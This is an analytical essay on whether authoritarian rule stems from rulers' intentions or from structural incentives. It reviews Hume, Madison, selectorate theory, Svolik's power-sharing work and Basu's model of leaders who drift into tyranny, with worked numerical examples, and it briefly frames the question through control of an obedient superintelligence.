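# Structural incentives and individual intentions in the rise of authoritarian power

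## What it would mean for circumstances to override a ruler's intentions

Political thinkers have long disagreed about where authoritarian rule comes from. Some look first to the ruler's ambitions, scruples and choices, while others argue that the pressures of his position would lead almost anyone to act the same way. The disagreement matters for judging anyone who seeks great power and promises to use it well. If authoritarian rule results mainly from a ruler's character, the public's main task is to pick the right person, but if it results mainly from his circumstances, an honest person in a badly designed office is also dangerous, and his sincerity offers little protection.

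AI raises the question in a new form, because a person or company that controlled an obedient superintelligence might hold more power than any past ruler. Such a system would far surpass the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work and would reliably do what its controller wants, whatever the effect on others. Most of the evidence, though, concerns kings, presidents and parties, so the terms have to fit them as well.

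### Power, structure and intention

Authoritarian power means rule by a person or group whom those ruled can neither lawfully remove nor effectively check. Scholars draw the line in different places. According to *Autocracy* (Anderson, Brownlee and Clarke, 2021), the political scientist Juan Linz, writing in 1964 with Franco's Spain in mind, described authoritarian regimes by the traits they share, whereas most datasets since the 1990s have counted every country without competitive elections. The newer method produces odd results in borderline cases. Zambia has held ten multi-party elections since 1964, with six peaceful transfers of power between presidents, yet one dataset codes it as an autocracy for the whole period to 2009 and another as a democracy for only two short spells. Anderson and colleagues prefer "politically exclusive rule", in which one group monopolises the state and no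 routine exists for others to share executive power or replace that group. The definition above is close to theirs but also requires a lack of effective checks, a condition they deliberately leave out.

A ruler can hold authoritarian power and still govern kindly, without cruelty or widespread poverty. "Good intentions" therefore covers two different aims, to benefit the people and to remain answerable to them. If a ruler wants to do good but also never to leave office, circumstances have not overridden his intentions when he becomes irremovable. For this question, a benign intention has to include both aims.

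Structure means the institutions, incentives and rivalries that a leader faces and did not choose alone. Leaders can change these conditions. In the general model in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an incumbent can at first choose any policy between −z and z, where a smaller z means tighter limits. A successful reform of size r widens the range to −(z + r) and z + r. The limits a leader faces in his second term may therefore result partly from what he did in his first. Intention means what a leader aims to do with power, as distinct from what he says or ends up doing.

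### Three claims of different strength

The claim that "the system made him a dictator" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about dictators often shift from one meaning to another.

In the strongest sense, circumstances override a ruler's intentions when authoritarian power would follow no matter who held the position. This treats the structure as a sufficient condition, which *Causal concepts* (2013), a set of definitions for causal language, describes as one or more conditions whose presence is enough to bring about the outcome. A single ruler who faced the same structure and stayed accountable would refute the claim. Its defenders can always reply that some further condition was missing in his case, but each such reply reduces the number of cases the claim covers.

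A more modest claim is that structural incentives make authoritarian rule more likely. Only a comparison across many cases could establish or refute this, because a single incorruptible ruler or fallen idealist could exist whether or not the claim is true.

On the weakest reading, structure only permits what a leader already wants. He could not have succeeded without weak limits on his power, but the result still depends on his aims. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, makes a similar distinction for turning points in a country's history. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do, and productive conditions bring about the particular outcome within those looser constraints. Applied to rulers, weak courts would be a permissive condition and the ruler's ambition a productive one.

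These claims imply different probabilities. Let p be the chance that a ruler with benign intentions ends up holding authoritarian power under weak limits, and q the chance under strong ones. If structure determines the outcome, p equals 1. If it raises the odds, p is greater than q but less than 1. If it merely permits that outcome, p and q are both close to zero, and structure has not overridden anyone's intentions.

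The view opposed to all three is that a leader's character decides the outcome, meaning that limits on power last only as long as the leader chooses to respect them. The table lists what each view predicts.

| | Weak limits | Strong limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign intention** | If structure determines: authoritarian power anyway. If it raises the odds: authoritarian power in some cases. If it merely permits, or if character decides: none. | Little or no authoritarian power on any view. |
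| **Authoritarian intention** | Authoritarian power, or a high chance of it, on every view. | If structure determines or permits: the limits hold. If it raises the odds: they usually hold. If character decides: a determined ruler breaks them. |

We can learn almost nothing about whether circumstances override intentions from a bad ruler under weak limits or a good ruler under strong ones, because every theory predicts the same result in each case. Yet these are the cases people cite most often. Mobutu Sese Seko, for example, took power in the Congo in 1965, quickly abolished competitive elections and looted the state, which either his intentions or the weak limits on his power could explain.

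The informative cases are harder to find. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded autocrats, a notable concession given that he explains most of what rulers do by their institutions. These examples count against the idea that weak limits on power always produce plunder, but they do not show that rulers under weak limits remain answerable, since he lists both men as autocrats. He also thinks that Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro wanted to help the poor and did great harm through bad ideas. That is a different kind of failure, because incentives need not have changed their aims, though the absence of checks may well have let their errors last longer.

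### Four routes

For p to exceed q, weak limits must somehow affect how a well-meaning person acts. The literature describes four ways this might happen.

Selectorate theory starts from the fact that every leader depends on supporters such as soldiers, officials and financiers. If they expect private rewards, a leader who spends the money on the public instead risks losing office to a rival who offers them more. He may still have good intentions, but he cannot act on them without taking that risk.

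A ruler's past acts can also trap him in office. A president who has jailed opponents or broken the law to survive a crisis may cling to power he no longer enjoys because he could face prison if he left. The structure of an organisation can also override its leaders' intentions. The few people who run a party, an army or a revolutionary movement from day to day tend to gain control of its information and appointments, whoever they are and whatever its purpose.

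Finally, circumstances can affect what intentions rulers have. The contest for power may favour the ruthless, so that benign candidates rarely win, or power may change those who hold it, as Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt implies. Both leave a country with a ruler of bad intentions, and they look the same from outside. But only the second overrides a ruler's good intentions, because a ruler who won through ruthlessness had none to begin with.

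### Designing for knaves

One response to these dangers is to build institutions that would work even if nobody in them meant well. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume took up a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only private interest, and should arrange the offices so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Otherwise, he wrote, a people can rely only on the goodwill of its rulers, which gives it no security.

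Hume accepted the political maxim that every man must be supposed a knave, though he found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He suggested two reasons for this. The first is that honour restrains people less when they act together, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore his opponents. The second is that an assembly follows its majority, so if self-interest moves just over half of the members, the whole body acts as if it had no honest members. This early version of the argument about organisations doesn't require anyone to be worse in public life than an ordinary partisan.

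His main example complicates the maxim. The House of Commons controlled the money, and Hume thought it could have taken all of the Crown's powers by attaching conditions to its grants. It did not, he argued, because the Crown had offices to give away, and most members stood to lose by such a usurpation. Yet he also wrote that the Crown prevailed with the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his main example of interest checking interest depended partly on virtue. He also conceded that, while a large assembly has a fairly stable average of talent and ambition, a power that is safe in the hands of one king or chief minister may be excessive in another's. His account therefore implies that a ruler's character matters more when a system concentrates more power in a single office.

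Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume, and its best-known application is in the American essays that Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote to defend the proposed federal constitution. *The Federalist 51* (1788), which Hamilton and Madison both claimed but scholars usually attribute to Madison, addresses how to keep the branches of government separate in practice once written boundaries have proved inadequate. Madison proposed giving the holders of each office the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others and should not depend on them for its pay. Since the legislature is naturally the strongest branch in a republic, it should be split into two chambers chosen in different ways. Elections remain the main control on government,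 and everything else is an "auxiliary precaution" in case they fail.

Madison also considered a ruler who stands above society and protects the weak from the majority. He rejected this as precarious, because a power independent of society might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. This remains the classical reply to the case for a benevolent autocrat, whose independence would let him do good but leaves no remedy if he does not.

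The argument implies nothing about how many rulers are bad. It holds if structure determines the outcome. It also holds if structure merely permits the outcome, as long as some candidates for office are knaves and nobody can reliably tell which. But it assumes that a politician's ambition is tied to his office, and Hume's remarks about party give reason to doubt this. A legislator who owes his career to the president's party may have no personal motive to defend the legislature.

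### Why intentions are hard to see

Voters could do without much of this machinery if they could read candidates' minds. A model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg shows why they usually cannot. In an early version, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, an incumbent proposes an institutional reform, such as a change to the courts, that would let him move policy further. He may be an "ideologue", who wants only the policy, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants the extra power for its own sake. Voters can see how large the reform is, but they can't tell which type of incumbent is proposing it.

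The reform has size ρ, voters want a policy change of size b, and the ruler is a closet autocrat with probability a. Voters lose (ρ − b)² from the gap between the policy they get and the one they want, plus a further ρ² if he is an autocrat. If they replace him, policy does not change and they lose b². They therefore keep him as long as (ρ − b)² + aρ² ≤ b², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2b / (1 + a). If b is 0.5 and a is 0.25, they will accept a reform of up to 0.8.

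Both types can work this out. In the equilibrium of most interest here, each proposes the largest reform voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the proposal which type made it. Voters could insist on reforms so small that only an ideologue would settle for them, but they would then give up policy changes they want. The published version, *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg 2025), concludes that support for an incumbent can lead to backsliding even when it comes from citizens who firmly oppose authoritarianism, and reports that a survey experiment in Poland supported the model's implications.

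Emergencies make a ruler's intentions even harder to judge. In *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, Jelnov and Senkov model a government that answers a crisis with restrictive measures. The measures may be the right response or a would-be dictator's first step, and neither the citizen nor the opposition knows the government's motives. Even people committed to defending democracy often disagree about whether a threat exists when the steps look legal, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis.

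Conduct in office is also a poor guide to a ruler's intentions because, under strong limits, even an ambitious leader has to behave well to keep his job. Bueno de Mesquita remarks that whether such leaders are civic-minded "cannot easily be discerned". He adds that new autocrats, who are most at risk in their first year or two, have reason to imitate democrats until they are secure. Patrice Lumumba, the Congo's first elected prime minister, was killed by his enemies within months of taking office in 1960, and Bueno de Mesquita concludes that nobody will ever know which kind of leader he was.

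People nonetheless confidently attribute conduct to character and neglect circumstances, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. *Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth* (Glaeser and Ponzetto, 2017) cites a 1967 experiment in which students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated how far each writer supported him, on a scale from 10 to 70. When writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were 60 for the pro-Castro essays and 17 for the others. When a lottery had assigned the sides, so that the essays held no information about their writers' views, the averages were still 44 and 23.

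Glaeser and Ponzetto then build the error into a model with three kinds of politician: the always honest, the never honest, and opportunists who behave well in a first term to win a second. Voters who underestimate the number of opportunists take good behaviour as proof of good character, and become too willing to let a well-behaved leader rule for life. Without elections, an opportunist loses his reason to behave well. Glaeser and Ponzetto acknowledge that the psychological evidence is less clear-cut than the model, and claim only that the error occurs sometimes. The warning to voters still holds, because opportunists have the same reason to behave well whether or not anyone misreads them.

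### Which comparisons could separate the causes

If no one can observe intentions directly, the remaining option is to hold either intentions or institutions constant while the other varies. Researchers can do this by comparing the same person under different institutions, or different people under the same institutions.

Leopold II is a striking example of one person ruling under two systems. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State as personal property. In Belgium, where he needed the cooperation of an elected parliament, he supported public works and a law that barred children under twelve from employment. In the Congo, his agents extracted rubber through forced labour, mutilation and murder, and may have killed as many as ten million people. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the ruler's upbringing,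 personality and period were the same in both cases.

The experiment is less perfect than that. The two populations differed in race, and Leopold may have cared less about Africans. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Mobutu, who was Congolese, later ruled the same country in much the same way. A deeper problem is that Leopold inherited the Belgian constitution but designed the Congo's government himself. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the real Leopold was the one in the Congo. If he is right, both halves of the experiment belong in the bottom row of the table, and they are good evidence that strong limits can restrain a bad ruler but no evidence that weak limits would corrupt a good one.

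To compare different people under the same institutions, researchers have studied leaders who die in office, since a death replaces the leader but leaves the rules in place, at least at first. But if a system promotes only one sort of person, the successor will resemble the dead leader. A lack of change in the country will then look like proof that individuals do not matter, even though no different sort of person has held power.

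The two causes are also not fully independent. Ames reports in *Agency and Structure in Latin American Regime Change* that economic development influenced the preferences of the region's political leaders, how radical they were, and how much both affected the fate of regimes. Part of what looks like a leader's own intention may therefore be a product of structure. The cleanest test of whether circumstances override good intentions would compare people who entered offices with weak limits on power to similar people who entered offices with strong ones. Both groups would need to have shown a commitment to remaining answerable before they had power, ideally by having suffered for it.

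## The view that a ruler's need for supporters decides how he rules

Selectorate theory holds that how a ruler governs depends on his need for supporters who could desert him. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it, and their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) is its fullest statement. They wanted to know why leaders who produce peace and prosperity so often lose office while others preside over war and corruption for decades. They explain the difference by how many supporters a leader needs and how many people could replace them.

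If this view is right, a ruler's character matters much less than most people think. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) concluded that civic-mindedness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good policy. Even a selfish leader will provide good policy if he needs millions of votes. A generous leader may be unable to provide it if he needs the support of only a dozen generals.

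The theory does rest on one assumption about what leaders want. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that every leader wants to stay in office, because nobody can achieve any other political aim without holding power. A president who wants to feed the poor therefore has the same reason to avoid a coup as one who wants to rob them.

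### Who chooses the leader

The selectorate is everyone with some formal or practical role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support he must keep. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate was nearly the whole adult population, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to political influence, but the winning coalition was small. Iraq under Saddam Hussein also had universal suffrage, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

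Democracies usually have a large selectorate and a large winning coalition, though the coalition can be smaller than a majority of voters. A prime minister may need only half the members of parliament, each of whom needs only about half the votes in a district, so a quarter of the voters can be enough. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of the theory on the forum LessWrong, quotes this calculation from the book. Local patrons can reduce the number further. In many Indian constituencies, according to the 2001 article, a patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so politicians had to satisfy the patrons more than the voters.

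### Private rewards and public goods

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1,000. He can divide it equally among the W members of his winning coalition, or he can spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 to every resident. Each supporter gets either 1,000/W in cash or 1 in clean water. If W is 10, each supporter would get 100 in cash and so prefers the cash. If W is 10,000, each would get only 0.1 in cash and so prefers the water. The two options are worth the same to supporters when W is 1,000.

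The number of residents does not affect the ruler's choice. In a country of a million people, the water would cost 1,000 and produce benefits worth 1,000,000, but a ruler with ten supporters would still do better to hand them the cash. In a similar example in the 2002 article, $1,000 buys a public good worth $20 to each person, so the ruler does better to provide it if he has more than 50 supporters. In the full model, leaders provide both public and private goods, and the proportion of public goods rises with the size of the coalition.

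*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), from the University of Chicago, presents a classroom version of the model in which a challenger may promise a public good that he wouldn't provide as an incumbent. The good costs p and is worth 1 to everyone. An incumbent's supporters know that they will receive any private rewards, so he provides the public good only if p is less than W, the number of supporters he needs. A challenger's potential supporters don't yet know whether they will be among those rewarded, so private rewards attract them less, and he should offer the public good whenever p is less than S, the size of the whole selectorate.

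In a model with a coalition of 10, a selectorate of 100,000 and a public good that costs 1,000, a politician would campaign on clean water but, once in office, pay off ten supporters instead. Observers would probably conclude that power had corrupted him, although his aims had not changed. The result depends on how the model treats uncertainty. In the 2002 article, the challenger names the people he will pay first, and this gap between campaigning and governing largely disappears.

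### Why supporters stay loyal

A rival can always promise the ruler's supporters more. He can offer to hand over the entire treasury on the day he takes power, but he can't bind himself to keep the people who helped him get there. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because nothing will make the person who gave it keep it later. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a new leader learns who is most attached to him as soon as he takes office and builds his lasting coalition from those people. A defector therefore has only a W/S chance of a permanent place. They acknowledge that in reality this learning takes years.

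A simplified version of their model shows how much this protects the incumbent. It assumes that all rewards are private, that supporters value money in proportion to its amount, and that personal attachments are negligible. The ruler has a budget R in each round and pays out a total of m. Supporters value a reward in the next round at d times the value of the same reward now, where d is less than 1.

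A supporter who stays loyal receives m/W in every round, which is worth (m/W)/(1 − d) today. One who defects receives R/W at once and then has a W/S chance of m/W in each later round, which is worth R/W + [d/(1 − d)] × (W/S) × (m/W). The ruler has to make loyalty at least as attractive as defection. Setting the two equal gives the smallest share of the budget he must pay:

m/R = (1 − d) / (1 − d·W/S)

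The general condition in the 2002 article reduces to this formula under the assumptions above. The table gives the share for patient and impatient supporters.

| | W/S near 0 | W/S = 0.25 | W/S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient supporters (d = 0.9)** | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| **Impatient supporters (d = 0.5)** | 50% | 57% | 67% |

The condition holds only while the winning coalition (W) is no more than about half of the selectorate (S), so the model doesn't extend to the point where W/S equals 1 and the share would algebraically reach 100%. If the rules require a larger coalition than that, an incumbent can survive by stopping his rival from assembling one. He then needs to keep the support of only S − W + 1 people, so further increases in W reduce what he must spend to stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare.

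Patient supporters can be paid less because they care more about the steady income they would risk by defecting. The formula also understates how much a large coalition requires of a ruler, because it leaves out public goods. Defectors still benefit from public goods, such as clean water, whoever governs. If public goods were the only reward, supporters would have nothing to fear from exclusion, and under the general condition the ruler would have to match everything his rival could offer. In this model, most of the pressure on a democratic leader comes from having to compete through public goods.

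The same reasoning implies that leaders, supporters and everyone else want different institutions. A leader prefers a small coalition and a large selectorate, and the obvious way to get both is universal suffrage with rigged elections. People outside the coalition want it to grow. Its members have mixed interests, because each newcomer dilutes their private rewards but also forces the leader to spend more. When the coalition is tiny, dilution outweighs the extra spending and members lose from expansion, but beyond a certain size they gain.

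A well-meaning autocrat who announces that he will share power more widely threatens the income of the few people who can remove him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that most African independence movements founded democracies and then quickly switched to rigged elections, as one would expect of leaders free to choose their institutions. But leaders who had wanted lasting power from the start would have done the same.

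### What the ruler does with the rest

In the example with a budget of 1,000, suppose that W is 10, S is 100,000 and d is 0.9. The ruler can keep his ten supporters by paying them about 10 each, which leaves him about 900. The theory doesn't determine how he uses it. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the transcript of a talk with Smith, Bueno de Mesquita said that a leader might spend it on pet projects or civic-minded ones, or might prefer to put it in a Swiss bank account.

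If the ruler can buy less than the full amount of clean water, he could stay in power by bribing ten people and still give everyone nine-tenths of the full benefit. Under the same institutions, a ruler who wanted to steal could keep the 900 for himself. The conditions that let a ruler plunder therefore give a benevolent one unusual freedom too. The smaller a ruler's coalition becomes, even if machines replace some of its members, the more what happens to the money depends on his own aims.

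Lee Kuan Yew and Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled the Philippines from 1965 to 1986, are a common illustration. Both argued that development needed a strong executive, and both professed concern for the poor. *Political Virtue and Economic Leadership* describes how Lee then brought Singapore great prosperity while Marcos enriched himself and impoverished his country. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The data of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give Lee's Singapore a coalition score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so either Lee was not a small-coalition ruler or the score is wrong.

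Broader evidence comes from growth rates. The 2001 article compared the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952 with the 179 most autocratic, and found that income per person grew by an average of 3.04% a year under the democrats and 1.78% under the autocrats. In the 2022 talk, however, Bueno de Mesquita reported regressions with many controls in which coalition size had no significant effect on the growth rate but did affect how much growth varied. Countries with small coalitions had much larger swings, especially when the leader changed, while those with large coalitions grew steadily whoever was in charge. This pattern would appear if rulers with slack used it in different ways, but differences in competence would also produce it.

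Slack is less useful to a ruler who also wants to remain answerable. He can pay for hospitals without giving up any control, but to make himself removable he has to accept a larger coalition and a greater risk of losing office. An autocrat who builds hospitals may therefore be acting on only one of the two aims that make up a benign intention.

The 2001 article estimated how long leaders lasted, depending on coalition size and performance, to see how much good government endangers a ruler with few supporters. It classed leaders as good performers if they kept out of military conflict and their countries' growth was in the top quarter of all countries. Bad performers were those whose countries had black-market premiums on foreign currency in the top quarter, a sign of opportunities for favoured insiders.

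| | Years with a 50% chance of survival | Years with a 25% chance | Years with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small coalition, good performance** | 5.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| **Small coalition, bad performance** | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| **Large coalition, good performance** | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| **Large coalition, bad performance** | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Bad performance shortened the tenure of leaders with large coalitions, however long they had already served. Among leaders with small coalitions, good performers did slightly better at first, and governing well became a disadvantage only for those who had already lasted for years. So the figures don't support the idea that a decent autocrat will quickly fall. The later disadvantage may also partly reflect the effect of long rule on performance, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's more recent work on leaders' time in office suggests that long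 rule itself encourages corruption.

### Crowds, allies and coups

Selectorate theory treats the struggle for office as a contest with known rules, in which a challenger who wins enough supporters takes over. In many dictatorships, nobody can enforce such rules. The political scientist Milan Svolik started from this fact in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) and argued that every dictator faces two problems. He has to control the mass of people he excludes from power and share power with the allies who help him do it.

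A ruler's allies are usually more dangerous to him than the public. Svolik found that, of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed about two-thirds and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Suppressing protest can also make the danger from allies worse, because a ruler who depends on the army to do it gives his officers weapons, money and a reason to think that he can't survive without them.

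No court or other independent authority can hold a dictator to a bargain, so power-sharing fails for the same reason as a challenger's promises. His allies can punish him only by rebelling, and that threat restrains him only while they are strong enough to carry it out. He therefore gains from weakening them a little at a time, and they gain from striking before he has finished. This can happen even if neither side is cruel, as long as each doubts that the other will keep its word indefinitely.

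Bueno de Mesquita argued in the Harvard Growth Lab talk that supporters who receive more than they need to stay loyal will wonder why. The ruler may be unsure how much loyalty costs, in which case the payments should fall as he learns. If they don't, his supporters may conclude that he is preparing a purge, and may plot a coup to prevent it.

Rulers protect themselves from their own armies through what political scientists call coup-proofing. They rotate commanders, appoint relatives, set intelligence services to watch one another and build a separate armed force to balance the regular army. The Saudi monarchy and the revolutionary Baathist governments of Iraq and Syria had very different ideologies, yet all kept such a force. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, built up a presidential guard, and the regular army's resentment of it contributed to the coup that overthrew him in 1966.

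Coup-proofing recurs among such different rulers because it serves almost any aim that requires staying in office. It can also weaken the limits on a ruler's power, since a guard that answers to him personally can protect him from a court order or a lost election as well as it can from ambitious generals. A leader who began by guarding against a coup could therefore reach authoritarian power without having sought it. His motive is hard to check, though, because a leader who wanted to escape the courts would also say that he feared a coup. The pattern is also partly a selection effect, because rulers who neglected to protect themselves had shorter careers, so fewer of them are among the dictators who lasted.

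Scholars disagree about whether dictators share the same aims. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* assumes that they all want to stay in office and take as much as they can, and it attributes differences in how long their regimes last to how credibly they can share power. Barbara Geddes has argued that leaders' goals differ between kinds of regime. In her account, some generals see their time in government as temporary and care most about keeping the armed forces united, which helps to explain why military regimes tend to be short-lived. If she is right, intentions affect how long unaccountable rule lasts. A model that gives every ruler the same goal can show that incentives are enough to produce a pattern, but it can't rule out her explanation.

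### The dispute over the statistical tests

The 2003 book supported the theory with regressions on outcomes ranging from economic growth to clean water. To measure the winning coalition, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gave each government one point if it was not military, one if its leader did not owe his position to heredity or an unopposed election, one if recruitment to the top office was open, and one if stable political groups competed nationally. They then divided the total by four. Their measure of the selectorate depends on how a country chooses its legislature and has only three values, and they called both measures crude.

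These scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with ordinary measures of democracy, so the book had to show that coalition size mattered in its own right. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found an error in how it did so. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had controlled only for the part of each democracy score that coalition size could not predict, which credited coalition size with everything the two measures had in common. Clarke and Stone proved that this produced exactly the same estimated effect of coalition size as not controlling for democracy at all.

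In the original results, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raised government spending by 2.3% of national income, as the theory implies. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy and income properly, the same change lowered it by 4.5%. Of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was, in their judgment, more than four times too high. A few results, including those for trade and measles immunisation, became stronger.

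In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect, as predicted, on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

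The two sides disagree partly because they controlled for different things. Three of the four questions used in the coalition score are also used in the standard democracy score. Controlling for the whole democracy score therefore removes some of what the coalition score should measure, while controlling only for the other elements attributes any other effects of competitive elections to coalition size. No regression on these data can fully separate these effects. The dispute matters less for judging whether good intentions can survive bad institutions, since both sides attribute the benefits to institutions of some kind and neither measured what any leader wanted. Leopold's two governments and later laboratory experiments allow more direct comparisons of coalition sizes.

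### Measuring coalitions in dictatorships

Other critics doubt the data. Kennedy published a general critique of the indicators in 2009. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, point out that a winning coalition is by definition part of the selectorate, yet in 1,513 of the book's 12,459 observations the coalition score is higher than the selectorate score. They propose measuring the coalition by the population share of the ethnic groups represented in the executive. This avoids impossible values, but it works only where ethnicity organises politics. A group can also have a minister in the cabinet even if its members have no say over who leads.

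Gallagher and Hanson's *Power Tool or Dull Blade* (2015) goes further and questions whether the concepts suit dictatorships at all. Where no effective rules govern how one leader replaces another, it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or how many supporters a ruler needs. This is a serious problem for the theory's account of authoritarian power, because a ruler's coalition is then hardest to count where its size should matter most. The scores illustrate the difficulty, since India, with its competitive elections, and the Soviet Union in 1990 both received the same 0.75 as Lee's Singapore.

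Gallagher and Hanson also think the model leaves out who the supporters are. It assumes they all want the same things, so only their number matters. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) tested this against East Asian cases. The coalitions behind Taiwan's and South Korea's authoritarian governments were arguably no larger than those in Mao's China and North Korea. But the capitalist governments relied partly on business interests that wanted growth, and their economies developed quickly. China changed course after 1978, and no change in its measured coalition could explain why.

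Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, add that the model counts schools and free speech as the same type of public good, so a ruler must increase or reduce them together. The governments of China and Vietnam instead provided education, infrastructure and growth while continuing to repress political opposition, which made an uprising less attractive and harder to organise. Gallagher and Hanson argue that, by the theory's logic, communist countries should all have turned out like North Korea.

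These cases are good evidence against the claim that a small coalition must lead to poverty. They are weaker evidence that a ruler's own aims made the difference, because he did not choose all his supporters, and a leader whose backers own factories has a selfish reason to promote industry. These rulers also governed without effective checks during their years of rapid growth, so the cases show that unaccountable rulers can serve the public in some ways, which the ruler's slack already allows.

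Bueno de Mesquita replied in the 2022 talk that the theory does not rule out such successes. He said that small coalitions produce more variable results, and that under some conditions a leader who expects a mass uprising is safer if he enlarges his coalition and provides more public goods. His classic example was Jerry Rawlings, who took power in Ghana by coup and later won multi-party elections. A ruler could therefore become more accountable for purely selfish reasons, or less accountable while wanting to do good.

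## The view that rulers are trapped by what they did to stay in power

A ruler may refuse to leave office, whatever his supporters want, because a successor could punish him for what he did to stay in power. Defenders of this view take good intentions more seriously than selectorate theorists do, because they try to explain how someone could become a tyrant without planning to.

The economist Kaushik Basu took up the problem after meeting Daniel Ortega, the president of Nicaragua, in 2013. Ortega had fought to overthrow the Somoza dictatorship and "still had the aura of a progressive leader", Basu recalls in *Dictators* (Oxford University Press, 2024). He then became a kind of tyrant Basu would not have predicted. *The morphing of dictators* (Basu, 2023) offers a model in which a leader who took power to help his country gets steadily worse and may regret it only when he has no way out.

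### A ruler who looks one term ahead

In the full argument, which The Wire's *How Strong Leaders Morph Into Tyrants* reprints, a leader decides in each term how much wrongdoing to commit in order to win another. Call the amount e, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that it equals his chance of staying. A term in office is worth x to him and a term out of office is worth y, which is less. Office may be valuable to him only because of the good he believes he can do there. Wrongdoing also causes him remorse, r(e), which grows faster as e rises. He chooses e to maximise:

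xe + y(1 − e) − r(e)

The ruler therefore stops when the remorse from a little more wrongdoing would equal the benefit of a better chance at another term.

The ruler's mistake is to treat the consequences of leaving office as fixed. What he does in this term makes it more dangerous to leave after the next one, because a successor will have more to investigate. That gives him more reason to stay, so he does worse things to keep power, which makes leaving more dangerous still. Basu attributes the mistake to present bias, the common habit of giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. He compares the ruler to the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off posting a parcel because the trip to the post office always seemed too much trouble that day.

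Basu proves that, for some parameter values in his model, a ruler who planned his whole career would serve one term without wrongdoing and leave, while a short-sighted ruler with the same aims would commit more wrongdoing with each term.

### A three-term example

With three terms, the ruler has two decisions to make, since in the last term he has no further term to win. Suppose that office is worth 10 per term, that retirement with a clean record is worth 5, and that an amount of wrongdoing e causes remorse of 12.5e². Suppose wrongdoing of e in the first term also reduces the value of leaving after the second to 5 − 50e. If e is 0.2, leaving is worth −5, which might mean prison. With these numbers, the short-sighted ruler always chooses e = (10 − value of leaving)/25.

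In his first term, the ruler chooses a level of wrongdoing of (10 − 5)/25, or 0.2. If he survives, he chooses (10 + 5)/25, or 0.6, in his second. His wrongdoing triples, although he values office and feels guilt just as he did before. The table shows what the second and third terms are worth to him after subtracting his remorse.

| | Chance | Value of terms two and three |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves after a clean first term** | Certain | 10 |
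| **Cheats and loses office after the first term** | 80% | 9.5 |
| **Cheats and loses office after the second term** | 8% | 0 |
| **Cheats and holds office for all three terms** | 12% | 15 |

Cheating is worth 9.4 on average, so he would have done better to leave. The ruler who falls after his second term has the most to regret, while one who lasts all three terms has no selfish reason for regret, at least in a model that ends after the third. In general, a ruler should wish he had left if retiring with a clean record is almost as good as trying to stay, and retiring after wrongdoing is far worse.

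A far-sighted ruler would work backwards from his last decision, a method called backward induction. He knows that if he commits wrongdoing of e in the first term and survives, he will commit 0.2 + 2e in the second. Given that, terms two and three together are worth:

10 + 5.5e − 52.5e² + 50e³

This is highest when e is about 0.06. He cheats less than a third as much as the short-sighted ruler, but he still cheats. Basu's proof compares leaving at once only with the short-sighted path. Under the timing in his main model, leaving at once is never quite the best plan, because a small enough wrong always gives the ruler some chance of another term with almost no penalty. The theorem does hold in this example if a ruler who cheats and loses is penalized immediately, a variant Basu describes in a footnote.

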